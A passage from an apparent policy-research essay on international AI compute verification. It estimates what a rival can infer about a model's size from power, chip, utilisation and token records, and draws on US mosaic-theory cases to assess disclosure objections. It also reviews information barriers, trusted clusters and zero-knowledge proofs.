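| Evidence | Range for active parameters | Factor either way |
|---|---|---|
| Starting range | 13 to 104 billion | 2.83 |
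| With register and slow power readings | 21 to 81 billion | 1.99 |
| With step time as well | 19 to 67 billion | 1.89 |
| With all of these and the utilisation log | 18 to 50 billion | 1.67 |
| With all of these and the token count | 19 to 51 billion | 1.63 |
| With all of these, the utilisation log and the token count | 22 to 27 billion | 1.11 |

Neither the utilisation log nor the token count narrows the range much alone. Adding the log to the register and power readings gives the rival 0.3 bits of information, and adding the token count instead gives 0.4. Adding both gives 2.6 bits, nearly four times the sum, and brings the central estimate to 24 billion, within 5 per cent of the published figure.

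The jump occurs because the formula for combined errors adds their squares, so the largest error dominates the total, and removing one of two large errors leaves the other in place. Most of the remaining error in the last row comes from not knowing how many chips were spares (Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack).

The level of power draw can't replace the utilisation log, because the energy used per operation varies too much, as Kimpson and colleagues found.

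### Removing or coarsening one record

An operator might ask to drop or blur one part of the full package. The table shows how well a rival could then estimate the active parameters.

| Change to the full package | Factor either way |
|---|---|
| No change | 1.11 |
| Power readings slowed to one a minute | 1.11 |
| Chip register removed | 1.26 |
| Token count rounded to the nearest ten trillion | 1.30 |
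| Utilisation log removed | 1.63 |
| Token count removed | 1.67 |
| Utilisation log and token count both removed | 1.89 |
| All power readings removed | 2.00 |

Slowing the meter protects nothing in this package, because the rival can calculate the parameters from the dates, the register, the utilisation log and the token count, without the step time. The verifier would lose a lot, because the method for recognising training from outside the building needs at least two readings a second. An operator who ranked the records by what each reveals alone might well have made a slower meter its main demand.

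Removing the register helps less than one might expect, because the rival can still estimate the number of chips by dividing the site's power by the draw of one chip. Analysts make similar estimates from satellite pictures of cooling equipment. In the table, we assume that the rival's estimate is accurate to within 25 per cent and that the rival knows the chip model from public sources.

Removing every power reading helps most, since the rival then has to guess how long the training lasted. (The table assumes two weeks to three months.) But the verifier wouldn't know the running time either, so it couldn't calculate the training compute.

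The token count is the best candidate for removal. Without it, the rival's range widens from 22–27 billion to 18–50 billion, while the verifier can still work out the training compute to within about 11 per cent from the chips, dates and utilisation. Rounding the count to the nearest ten trillion gives roughly half as much protection as removing it, measured on the logarithmic scale, but might be a reasonable compromise if the verifier has some use for the figure.

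Two things could undo this protection. First, a rival that knows the industry's usual ratio of tokens to parameters to within a factor of two can still estimate the active parameters to within a factor of about 1.4. Second, the operator could easily reveal the batch size instead. For example, the published report on Beam says that the learning rate rose over the first 3,547 steps, which covered 178.53 billion tokens, or 50.3 million tokens a step. If the batch size stayed the same throughout, the 473,000 steps shown by the power meter covered 23.8 trillion tokens, which is the number the operator had withheld. The rival could then estimate the active parameters to within a factor of 1.11 again.

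With a slow meter, the rival could not count the steps, and the factor would be 1.79 even if the rival knew the batch size. The benefit of slowing the meter therefore depends on what else is in the package. Slowing it achieves nothing if the operator declares the token count, but helps a great deal if the operator withholds the count and the batch size leaks.

These factors come from one training run and several guessed ranges, and different guesses would change them. The calculation also treats the guesses as independent, although companies that train larger models tend to use more tokens. The order of the rows is more reliable than the second decimal place, but the order could also change for a rival with an inside source on utilisation.

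### Evaluation scores and staffing

Beam's evaluation scores would give a rival a fairly good idea of its capabilities. Beam scored 90.6 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 80.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a command-line environment. GLM 5.2, another open-weight model, scored 91.2 and 81.0. The rival could reasonably conclude from these two tests that the models were about equally capable, but Beam scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, with 36.0 to GLM 5.2's 40.5.

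The scores reveal much less about active parameters. GLM 5.2 has 40 billion, so a rival that assumed equal scores meant equal size would have been wrong by a factor of 1.7. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 90.9 on GPQA Diamond with 16 billion active parameters, while Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 87 with 55 billion. Adding such scores to the package would hardly change the table above.

A test of factual recall, like the one Li designed, gives a rough idea of a model's total parameters, which the power and shipment records don't reveal. Beam scored 41.8 on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. The models with the closest scores, GLM 5.2, Inkling and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, have between 744 and 975 billion parameters. Beam has 501 billion, so the rival would have guessed 1.5 to 2 times the true number, a larger error than is typical of Li's purpose-built test.

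A staffing declaration adds even less about size. If Reflection had declared its staff by specialism, the list would probably have included many people working on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, and on the isolated test environments that this training needs. A rival might have correctly inferred that the company was building a model to write software and use tools, but would have learned little, because most leading companies were doing the same in 2026. The list also would not have shown which tasks Reflection had chosen.

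The power meter and the register might be better evidence of direction. After the first stage of training, Reflection spent about four weeks on reinforcement learning with about 10,500 chips, more than it had used before. A rival that saw a second long period of high load, without the regular cycle of the first, could guess that the company was putting much of its effort into reinforcement learning. The guess could be wrong, since a site that had begun serving customers might look much the same.

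### What the records leave hidden

This package doesn't reveal the total parameter count, but a log of storage traffic would, even if it recorded only volumes. Each full saved copy of Beam during the first stage took up 7.7 terabytes. Such copies typically need between 12 and 18 bytes per parameter, because they include the values that the training program uses to calculate its next update. Few operators would think of file sizes as sensitive, but dividing the size by the bytes per parameter gives 430 to 640 billion parameters, a much better estimate than the one from factual recall.

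The data mixture leaves almost no trace in the physical records, since a token of code takes as much arithmetic as a token of English. Beam's training text was 35 per cent English web pages, 35 per cent code, 24 per cent science and mathematics, and 5 per cent web pages in other languages. High coding scores would hint at a large share of code, but later training could also have produced them. The token count overstates how much text the company had, because Reflection had 13.7 trillion different tokens and used many of them more than once to reach 23.8 trillion.

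These records also don't show the training method, including how many experts the model has, how it chooses among them, or what Reflection did to keep the training stable. Nor can a verifier use them to determine how much computing the reinforcement learning took. At peak speed, 10,500 chips could do 5.7 × 10^25 operations in four weeks, but the true figure must be far lower because about four-fifths of the job's resources were generating attempts at tasks, not updating the model. The rule of six operations per parameter per token doesn't fit this stage. A verifier could therefore be fairly sure that the first stage stayed below 10^25 FLOP and still not know whether the whole of Beam's training did.

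Finally, the records can't reliably divide a site's activity among several jobs. The example assumed that the register covered only the racks used for the first stage. If it had listed all 10,500 chips and the rival had assumed that they were all training one model, the rival's chip count and its estimate of the active parameters would both have been 1.7 times the true figures. Reflection also ran lower-priority work on the spare chips in each rack, which adds to the reading on the same meter. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* avoids most of this difficulty by giving the main job 90 per cent of the simulated site's peak computing power. The researchers note that working out which job a cycle belongs to, and how large that job is, would require energy measurements, which are only a loose guide to the amount of computing.

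## Judging an objection that rests on aggregation

An operator can refuse almost any measure by claiming that the record, though harmless alone, would complete a mosaic. This is sometimes true. In the reconstruction of Beam's training, the number of training tokens looked unimportant, but a rival with the other records could use it to estimate the model's size closely. But an operator that dislikes inspection can also use the claim as an excuse. US officials have made such claims for more than fifty years, and judges have had to decide whether to believe them, so the American cases are a good guide to judging whether a refusal is sound.

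The comparison has limits. In most of these cases, a government withholds information from its own citizens because a foreign enemy might also read it, whereas an AI operator may fear the verifier itself. A verifier that gets nothing can also refuse to sign the agreement, but a citizen who loses in court has to accept the result.

### Four cases

Victor Marchetti left the CIA in 1969 and planned to write about it. He had promised in writing to keep its secrets, so the agency sought a court order making him submit his manuscripts for review. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld such an order for classified information that was not already public. The judges doubted that they could tell which details mattered, since what "may seem trivial to the uninformed" could mean a great deal to someone with a broad view of the subject. When Marchetti finished his book,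 the CIA demanded 339 cuts, but it dropped about half of them once it had to discuss them one by one, and insisted on only 168.

In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued officials over the interception of their overseas messages. The government refused to reveal whether the National Security Agency (NSA) had acquired any particular person's messages. The sender and recipient would know which circuit had carried a message, so even a seemingly harmless yes or no could tell them whether the NSA was monitoring that circuit. Enough of these answers together would reveal the agency's coverage. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, accepted this reasoning and compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic.

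*CIA v. Sims* (1985) concerned MKULTRA, a CIA programme that paid universities and other institutions in the 1950s and 1960s to study the control of human behaviour. A lawyer and the head of a health research group asked who had done the work. The CIA named 59 institutions that had agreed to be identified, but withheld the names of 21 others and of all the individual researchers. The Supreme Court held that the researchers were intelligence sources, so the law let the CIA protect their identities. It let the CIA withhold the institutions' names too, because an observer who knew where a project took place might work out who had run it. The justices thought the agency's director was better placed than a judge to see the whole picture.

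After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government detained more than a thousand people. In *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003), civil liberties groups asked for the detainees' names, their lawyers' names, and the dates and places of arrest. A trial judge ordered the government to release the names. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* recounts that the D.C. Circuit relied on the mosaic argument to uphold the government's refusal to disclose the information. Two of the three judges accepted that a complete list would show terrorist groups which of their members investigators had found and how the investigation was proceeding. Although any detainee could speak to the press, none could supply the complete list. The third judge, David Tatel, objected that the government had explained its fears too vaguely to justify withholding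 such broad categories of information.

These decisions rest on different legal grounds: a secrecy promise, a privilege for state secrets, a law protecting intelligence sources, and an exemption for law enforcement records. The mosaic is therefore less a rule of law than an argument that judges have found persuasive in several settings. *Halkin* has the clearest reasoning, because anyone can follow how one answer could identify one circuit. *Center for National Security Studies* has the weakest, because the government treated everyone it had detained as part of the same mosaic, whether or not they had any connection with terrorism.

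### The test for a compilation

Executive Order 13526 (2009) allows US officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items only if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. *Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) explains that, to meet those standards, an official has to determine that disclosure could be expected to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage.

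This is also a reasonable first test in AI verification. Together, the customs file and the electricity meter from the opening example reveal roughly how much computing a training run used. Neither reveals this alone, so the pair could pass. Two registers of the same chips would fail, however long the combined list was, because combining them reveals no new relationship.

The test covers a known set of items and doesn't directly address the more common worry that one record might be dangerous when combined with something a rival already has. Earlier executive orders addressed that worry by letting officials consider the damage a disclosure might cause "in the context of other information". Perlin notes that the 2009 order dropped this language but that courts still accept the argument. Courts also haven't always examined compilations closely. The Department of Justice describes a case about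 compiled Army information in which the D.C. Circuit held that the Army's sworn statements deserved "the utmost deference".

### Evidence that the effect is real

In 1982, FBI director William Webster described a test called Operation Mosaic. The FBI reviewed files that it had released under the Freedom of Information Act with everything it considered sensitive removed. It found that harmless-looking passages, combined with other releases or a requester's own knowledge, could give clues to an informant's identity or an investigation's extent. *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2016), a legal complaint by the historian Ryan Shapiro, quotes Webster's account.

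Using real releases was a sensible design, but the published result is weak evidence. Webster's account doesn't say how many files the FBI reviewed or how many informants it could have exposed, and a clue falls well short of an identification. If the reviewers already knew who the informants were, they would have noticed hints that an outsider would miss. In *Operation Mosaic*, a request for the FBI's records of the test, Gradecki (2016) stated that nobody had ever made the test's details or results public. The FBI replied that it had no matching documents.

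Shapiro alleges that Operation Mosaic was partly a public relations effort to persuade Congress to narrow the act. When he requested records about it, an FBI search log listed 28 files as relevant or possibly relevant, but the FBI later told him they were irrelevant or that it had destroyed them. In 2019, the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* that the FBI had not explained this adequately. The operation is therefore good evidence that the FBI worried about aggregation, but weak evidence of how often aggregation exposes anyone.

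The Nth Country Experiment is more informative. In 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California wanted to know how hard it would be for a country without nuclear weapons to design a nuclear bomb. It asked two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to try, using only unclassified sources. One left early and was replaced by a third physicist. They could use a library and computers. If they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's experts told them what the result would have been.

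The physicists chose the more difficult of the two well-known types of bomb. They finished a design after about three person-years of work, spread over two and a half years. The laboratory's weapons designers concluded that it would probably have worked, with an explosive force similar to the Hiroshima bomb's.

Three people and one design are a small sample. The experts' answers may also have helped the physicists avoid mistakes, although a real country could have learned the same things by running its own tests. The physicists produced only a design on paper and didn't have to obtain plutonium or manufacture anything. Much of the laboratory's summary report is still secret, so outsiders can't check how good the design was.

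The experiment's main limitation for judging a refusal is that the physicists had the whole open literature. They showed that experts could assemble public pieces into something very sensitive, but not that any single publication was decisive. An official in 1967 therefore could not have used the experiment to decide whether to withhold the next physics paper. To test whether one source mattered, the laboratory would have needed a second team working without it.

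Jaffer (2010) makes a similar distinction in *The Mosaic Theory*. He considers it uncontroversial that insignificant facts can become significant together. The controversy begins, he argues, when a government uses this idea to justify withholding information, silencing someone or collecting private data. An operator that cites the Nth Country Experiment has supported only the uncontroversial claim.

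### Claims that nobody can refute

David Pozen made the first detailed study of the mosaic argument in 2005, while he was a law student at Yale. FreeGovInfo's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”* reproduces his abstract, which calls the theory "essentially valid" but criticises applications of it that are unfalsifiable and prone to abuse and overbreadth.

Pozen said in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* that a requester can hardly disprove an agency's claim that an unknown adversary might use a fact in some unknown way. The argument also has no clear limit, since almost any fact could become dangerous when combined with another. Agencies may therefore use it when they know their other arguments are weak. Pozen still wanted judges to defer to experts on plausible threats, but to keep reviewing their claims.

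His example of overbreadth was *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft* (2002), in which an appeals court let the government close a whole class of deportation hearings after the September 2001 attacks without considering each one. According to Just Security, the court reasoned that information presented at a hearing could help terrorists avoid detection, and that missing information could show them what investigators hadn't discovered. By that reasoning, no hearing could be safe to open, whatever was said in it. Another appeals court rejected the same policy that year, partly because it saw no limit to the argument.

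In 2005, Pozen knew of only one case under the Freedom of Information Act in which the mosaic argument had failed. In *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, a reporter wanted summary statistics on the FBI's use of search warrants that allow agents to delay telling the target. The government argued that adversaries could learn the pattern of use and adapt to it. The judge examined how adversaries would do this, found the argument too weak and ordered the government to release the statistics.

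An AI operator's claim can be just as hard to refute if it is vague. No evidence could disprove "This would help rivals understand our training". A verifier can dispute a more specific claim, such as "This would let a rival that has the chip register estimate the active parameters to within 10 per cent", because it could turn out to be false.

### How often judges check

Perlin studied how closely judges examine national security claims under the Freedom of Information Act. She collected 106 rulings published after the 2009 executive order and scored the government's written explanation in each case without looking at the outcome. Scores ranged from 0, for little more than stock phrases, to 3, for explanations that identified concrete harms and described how disclosure would cause them. Ten Yale students scored a random sample, and their average scores matched hers.

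| Government's explanation | Rulings | For secrecy | Undecided, or more information ordered | Against secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clearly inadequate) | 21 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 (doubtful) | 26 | 18 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 (doubtful) | 18 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 (clearly adequate) | 41 | 35 | 4 | 2 |

The government won 76 per cent of rulings when its explanation was clearly inadequate and 85 per cent when it was clearly adequate. Perlin found no statistically significant link between the quality of the explanation and the result, even after controlling for the records' classification level, whether the judge had read them and the party of the presidents who appointed the judges.

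However, the study compared only 21 rulings with 41, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap is wide, running from 12 points in favour of bad explanations to 30 points in favour of good ones. Better explanations may help more than the study could detect. The study also covers all national security claims, not only those about mosaics, and a high success rate doesn't prove that the secrecy was unjustified. The firmer finding is that a clearly inadequate explanation was usually enough to win.

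Deferring to officials is a problem partly because their predictions are unreliable. In 1971, Erwin Griswold argued the government's case against publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. According to *National Security Secrecy* (2017), he later admitted that he had never seen "any trace of a threat to the national security" from their publication.

Closer review can change the result. Perlin describes a lawsuit in which the Washington Post asked for records of the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. The case involved about 2,000 documents, so the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who works for the judge. Seven years into the lawsuit, the special master examined a sample and questioned some of the secrecy. The Defense Department then reviewed the documents again and released many of them, including the text of an Associated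 Press news report, which its written explanations had not revealed to be a published story.

### When the explanation would reveal the secret

Governments reply that they can't always spell out an inference without giving the secret away. In *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia discusses an example from the FBI in which a criminal suspects an associate of informing and asks for the FBI's notes on its search for records about that person. If the FBI normally releases such notes but blacks them out when it has an informant to protect, the criminal can infer from the redaction that the associate is an informant.

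The FBI's solution was to withhold all such notes for 25 years. The court agreed that the problem was serious but found the policy too broad. Lawfare reported that in 2017 the judge accepted a narrower version, which let the FBI withhold search records case by case where releasing them could help someone build a mosaic that revealed protected information. According to Justia's *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice*, this covered 42 requests to which the FBI had replied that it had no records. The judge also let the FBI submit one of its explanations to him alone.

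Often, though, an agency can explain an inference in public without harm. In another case, the FBI wanted to withhold administrative file numbers belonging to its staff. It conceded that a number alone might reveal nothing personal, but explained that someone could cross-reference it with public information to learn whether a person worked for the FBI, on what kind of matter and in which area. A judge accepted this, according to the Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018). The FBI had described what it wanted to protect, which pieces of information could reveal it and how, without identifying any agent.

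AI operators can usually do the same, because the inferences they fear are mostly ordinary arithmetic. Everyone in the field knows how to calculate a model's size from its training compute and token count, so an operator can demonstrate the calculation with made-up numbers. The operator has to keep secret only the real inputs and any unusual feature of the model that makes a record more revealing than it looks.

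A small closed panel that both sides trust could review that secret part. The operator would give the panel a sealed explanation, and the panel would check the calculation and tell the verifier only whether the objection had succeeded. The US cases suggest that the panel needs members who can do the calculation themselves, since judges who felt unqualified tended to defer. They also suggest that it needs someone assigned to argue against the operator in its closed sessions, because a judge who reads a secret explanation alone hears only one side.

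The FBI's informant problem would remain in a milder form. If operators filed sealed objections only when they were building something unusual, the filing itself would reveal that they were. The panel could prevent most of this leakage by requiring every operator to submit a sealed filing for every measure, even if only to say it has no objection. The verifier would still learn each decision, but a yes or no reveals at most one bit.

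### How much collection is too much

Even an honest panel may struggle to say when a package reveals too much. US courts have faced this problem under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts police searches. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), officers tracked a car by GPS for 28 days. The Supreme Court ruled against them because they had attached the device to the car, but five justices also suggested that tracking for so long was a problem in itself, even though anyone could have watched each trip. Justice Alito thought four weeks was clearly too long, but didn't say where the limit was. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court held that police normally need a warrant to obtain seven days of a phone's location records, and left open whether they need one for a shorter period.

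Just Security notes that the legal scholar Orin Kerr has questioned how a court could determine when a mosaic exists. A verifier's records raise the same difficulty, because each month of power readings adds a little and no particular month completes the mosaic. The objection also falls on whichever measure the verifier requests last, although removing an earlier one might protect the secret just as well. In the masked-bit example, records A and B are each harmless alone but reveal everything when combined. An operator that has handed over A can object to B, but it has no better reason to object to B than to A. If an objection to the last measure succeeds, the verifier should be able to keep that measure by giving up another whose removal would eliminate the same exposure.

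Governments have also used the mosaic argument both to keep information from the public and to justify gathering more of it (Pallitto, 2012, *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation*). A state that is both operator and verifier will likewise be tempted to call its own records too revealing while insisting that a rival's records are useless unless it gets all of them. An agreement should therefore apply the same standard to every state's requests and refusals.

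### A checklist for objections

Under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency has the burden of justifying secrecy. An AI agreement could likewise make the operator show five things:

1. **The secret.** The operator names the fact it wants to protect, how precisely a rival would learn it, which rival it fears and how long the fact will matter.
2. **The pieces.** It lists the other records and public facts the rival would need, and explains how the rival would get each one.
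3. **The inference.** It sets out the steps from the pieces to the secret, with a calculation where possible.
4. **What this piece adds.** It compares the rival's best estimate with and without the disputed record. This is the record's added exposure.
5. **Why a coarser version would not do.** It shows that a rounded, delayed or yes-or-no version would still reveal too much, or would be useless to the verifier.

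If the objection doesn't identify the secret, the pieces or the inference, the panel should send it back. Judges can do this too, but in Perlin's sample they left the question open or asked for more in only about 15 per cent of rulings. If the disputed record adds almost nothing, the panel should reject the objection, and if a coarser version would work, the operator should provide that version. An objection that meets all five conditions shows that the exposure is real, but the two sides still have to negotiate whether the agreement can work without the measure.

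Showing what a piece of information adds is the hardest step, and the one most often missing from the US cases. Perlin proposes that agencies should have to report a probability when they justify secrecy, which would at least give a judge something definite to question. AI operators can go further by testing the claim. The panel could choose an older model whose size is known to the operator but not to outsiders, and ask two teams of engineers to estimate that size from the model's records, leaving the disputed record out of one team's copy. If both estimates were equally good, the operator would have little basis for its objection. A more skilled rival might still do better than either team, but a few trials would take little effort compared with a dispute that holds up a treaty.

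### One refusal that passes and one that fails

Suppose an operator is training an unreleased model under an agreement that limits training compute. The verifier, a rival state, already receives the chip register, dated power readings and a utilisation log. It now asks for the exact number of training tokens, and the operator refuses.

The secret is the number of active parameters to within about 10 per cent, which the operator wants to keep from the rival state's AI companies until release. The pieces are the three records the state already has. The inference is the calculation from the Beam example. If the errors are also the same as in that example, the token count would narrow the rival's estimate from within a factor of 1.67 to within 1.11, a gain of 2.3 bits.

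The panel should ask whether the rival could guess the token count from the industry's usual ratio of tokens to parameters. In its sealed filing, the operator shows that it uses four times the usual ratio, so the guess would be badly wrong. A public filing would have revealed that ratio. Rounding the count to the nearest ten trillion would still give the rival about one bit of information and would help the verifier little, since the verifier doesn't need the count to calculate the training compute. The operator's refusal to disclose the count therefore passes, but it would have failed if the rival could already work out the count from a disclosed batch size and a meter fast enough to count training steps.

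A second operator has already declared its token count and provides a chip register, a utilisation log and one power reading a minute. The verifier asks for at least two power readings a second so that it can recognise large-scale training. The operator refuses because rapid readings "could be combined with other data to expose proprietary methods". The panel sends the objection back because the operator hasn't identified the secret at risk, the records that would be combined, or how someone could infer the secret from them.

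The operator then names the number of active parameters as the secret and cites *Energon*. But the program in that study only had to choose among nine known models, and this model is new. As in the Beam example, knowing the step time would also not improve the estimate the rival can already make from the other records. The faster readings therefore add nothing about that secret, and the operator has not justified its refusal.

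The operator could have made a better case by naming the batch size. A fast meter would let the rival count the training steps, and dividing the declared token count by the number of steps would give the batch size to within about 5 per cent. That is a real exposure, a gain of about 4 bits over the rival's starting range in the Beam example. But the verifier only wants to know whether large-scale training is taking place, so the meter could analyse the fast readings on site and report only yes or no. The refusal would still be unjustified, but the operator would keep its batch size secret.

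## Restricting what each measure reports

A meter that analyses its readings on site and sends out only a yes or no is one example of a general way to limit joint exposure, which is to let a measure see a lot but report little. Whatever a device measures inside, a rival who sees only its reports cannot learn more bits than the reports contain. If S is the secret, R is the full set of reports and P is what the rival already knows, then

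I(S; R | P) ≤ H(R) ≤ number of bits in R

The first inequality holds because the reports can't remove more uncertainty about the secret than there was about the reports themselves. The second holds because *n* bits can take only 2ⁿ values, and uncertainty is greatest when all of them are equally likely.

The limit applies to any rival and any secret, even if the records aren't independent. An assessor can therefore safely add up the sizes of the reports, but not the amounts each record reveals on its own. In the masked-bit example, records A and B contain one bit each, so together they can reveal at most two bits, and they actually reveal one.

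Suppose a package contains twelve pass/fail checks that each report once a month. Their 144 answers a year reveal at most 144 bits. If each check passes 99 per cent of the time, the rival can nearly always predict the answer, so each answer reveals only 0.08 bits on average, or about 12 bits a year in total. Either rate is too slow to leak the weights, since even 4 trillion bits would take about 28 billion years at 144 bits a year.

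But a parameter count carries only about 6 bits of information, so even 12 bits of reports could contain it. The reports may reveal nothing about the count, but their small size doesn't guarantee that.

### Choosing the questions

For a short secret, the choice of questions matters more than the number of bits. A verifier free to choose its own questions could identify the model's size among the 73 possibilities with seven yes-or-no answers, which is less than one month's allowance of checks. It would first ask whether the model has more than 316 billion active parameters, then halve the remaining range with each further question.

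Suppose the agreement fixes a single question, such as whether a model's training compute stayed below 10^26 FLOP. Asking it every month about the same finished model reveals at most one bit in total, and only 0.29 bits if the rival was already 95 per cent sure of the answer. An agreement should therefore fix its questions in advance and take the thresholds from its own rules. If an operator instead proposes a threshold that suits its unreleased model, the threshold reveals roughly how large the model is.

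Failures need separate attention because a failure with a 1 per cent chance of happening carries 6.6 bits, enough to identify the parameter count if the count determines which check fails. If that 1 per cent consists entirely of false alarms, an honest operator with 144 checks a year should still expect one or two failures. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, points out that a failed check doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, faulty software or a stray hardware error. He wants the two sides to agree beforehand on how much more the operator must disclose at each stage of an investigation. An assessor should count those disclosures as part of the package, because they could easily exceed the year's 12 bits.

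The limit also has to cover everything the rival can observe about a report, including when it arrives. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so a one-bit verdict that can arrive at any second could carry another 21 bits in its timing. Releasing verdicts at a fixed time prevents this.

### Information barriers

Nuclear arms control specialists have worked on this kind of restricted reporting for decades. When a state that has agreed to dismantle warheads presents an object as a warhead, the inspector worries that it is a fake and that the real one is in a secret reserve, while the owner worries about revealing the design. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes the usual solution, an information barrier. Instruments measure the object, an electronic or software layer hides the raw data, and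 the inspector sees only a pass or fail for each attribute the two sides have agreed to check.

The list of attributes can itself be sensitive, because it has to describe real warheads. Inspectors can instead compare the object with a reference warhead, but then they need to know that the reference is genuine, and nobody has fully solved that problem.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a comparison that never records the secret image. The owner secretly preloads the detectors with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. A matching object fills in the negative and leaves a uniform blank, while a fake leaves a visible pattern. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment that confirmed key parts of this method. A pass reveals almost nothing beyond the match, but a failure can reveal how the two objects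 differ.

Both sides also have to trust the barrier. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), nobody can yet physically inspect every part of a modern digital chip, so the researchers built a barrier from simpler analogue circuits. It distinguished a highly enriched uranium object from a depleted uranium fake with high confidence, without revealing anything else about the object's isotopes.

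Information barriers work in laboratories, but no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) says that fear of leaks had prevented warhead authentication from being used in practice for more than fifty years. It proposes judging each method by how much an inspector learns, given what the inspector already knew, which is the same idea as marginal exposure. An AI agreement that depends on an information barrier should give both sides plenty of time to accept the device.

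### Coarser measurement and its price

An operator that distrusts the barrier may prefer an instrument that never collects the detail. This works when the verifier doesn't need the detail, as with the rounded token count in the Beam example, but not for recognising training from a site's power draw, which requires it.

That check needs a fast meter with short averages, because averaging over τ seconds shrinks a cycle that repeats *f* times a second to this fraction of its original size:

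|sin(π*f*τ) / (π*f*τ)|

If power use rises and falls once a second, averaging it over half a second leaves 64 per cent of the swing. Averaging over one second removes the swing completely, because every reading covers one full cycle. In the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, lengthening the average from half a second to one second cut detection from 94 to 32 per cent, even with 20 readings a second. A one-minute average leaves at most about 0.5 per cent of the swing.

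Monthly energy totals would therefore hide the step time, but they would also make the check impossible, because the verifier needs to see the same repeating cycle that the operator wants to keep secret. The totals can't replace the check either, since Kimpson and colleagues found that energy use puts only a loose limit on how much hidden computing is possible.

A fast meter behind an information barrier avoids the problem. At 20 readings a second and 16 bits a reading, it would collect about 28 million bits a day but could report just one bit. How much the report reveals still depends on what it includes. The detection program sorts cycles into 23 frequency bands, so a report that included the band could carry 4.5 bits and would reveal the approximate step time. A report of only whether the cycle was strong enough to count as training carries at most one bit.

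A verifier that receives only a verdict can't recheck it or apply a better program to old data. The operator could keep the raw readings in sealed storage to allow this later, but the two sides would then need somewhere to analyse them.

### Trusted clusters

Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that the two sides secure jointly. The verifier supplies and runs the computers, so it can trust the result. The operator controls the surrounding room, where it blocks cables and radio signals, checks that staff don't carry data out, and limits how much information leaves. If the operator knows in advance which tests the verifier will run, it can check the content of the outgoing message as well as its length.

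Cankaya describes a more detailed version, which works as follows:

1. Network taps compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the traffic in and out of a group of AI servers. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the traffic.
2. The verifier later picks some hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link to a sealed room at the operator's site.
3. The operator supplies the data behind those hashes. If the data are missing or don't match, the operator fails the check.
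4. Three separate sets of computers re-run the declared work and test whether it followed the rules. The operator trusts one set, the verifier another and a third party the last.
5. The computers compare their verdicts. A verdict leaves the room only if they agree, and both sides see exactly what leaves.

Random sampling keeps the report small. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator that misreported one record in a thousand. A single verdict could cover all 3,200 challenges.

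The main leak is through faults. The verifier's computers handle the operator's model, so they could deliberately return a wrong answer to block a verdict and use the missing verdict as a signal. Cankaya counts this as one bit per fault and wants a limit on the number of faults. That count is too low if the verifier can choose when the fault occurs. With one verdict a day and one tolerated fault a year, the 366 possible patterns, including no fault, can carry 8.5 bits, more than the whole parameter count carries. Issuing fewer verdicts and investigating every fault would both help.

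Message timing can also leak information, so in this design the operator relays outgoing messages in batches or at random times, and the verifier checks that the operator hasn't altered them. If each hash covers a fixed amount of traffic, counting the hashes also shows how busy the site was. If the operator labels groups of hashes as "file download" or "prompt completion" to help the verifier choose its challenges, it also discloses what kind of work its servers were doing.

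Cankaya avoids any processor that both sides must trust, because nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build one and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In Cankaya's design, both sides need to inspect only simple optical parts, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres. A trusted execution environment would need less equipment, but *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that its security depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. If those numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles its keys, the environment is no longer secure. China would find that risk hard to accept if the manufacturer were American.

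All this was still at the design stage in 2026. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration version of the network device in a few months. Scher and Thiergart rated a mutually trusted data centre as moderately feasible within one to six years. They noted that simple precautions, such as on-site staff with little outside contact, could work sooner if governments were willing.

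### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, set out a design for large training runs:

1. Before training, the operator publishes a hash that commits it to a training specification, a dataset and a set of starting weights. It can also promise to stay below a stated number of operations.
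2. During training, the chips hash intermediate results at every step, and network taps hash the traffic between servers as independent evidence.
3. The verifier picks a random step and random entries from its results. The operator re-runs that step and privately gives the values to a public checking program.
4. The program confirms that the values match the hashes and that the arithmetic is correct. The verifier receives only a proof of this.

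If at least 1 per cent of the entries were wrong, a check of 4,605 of them would miss the problem about once in 10^20 tries.

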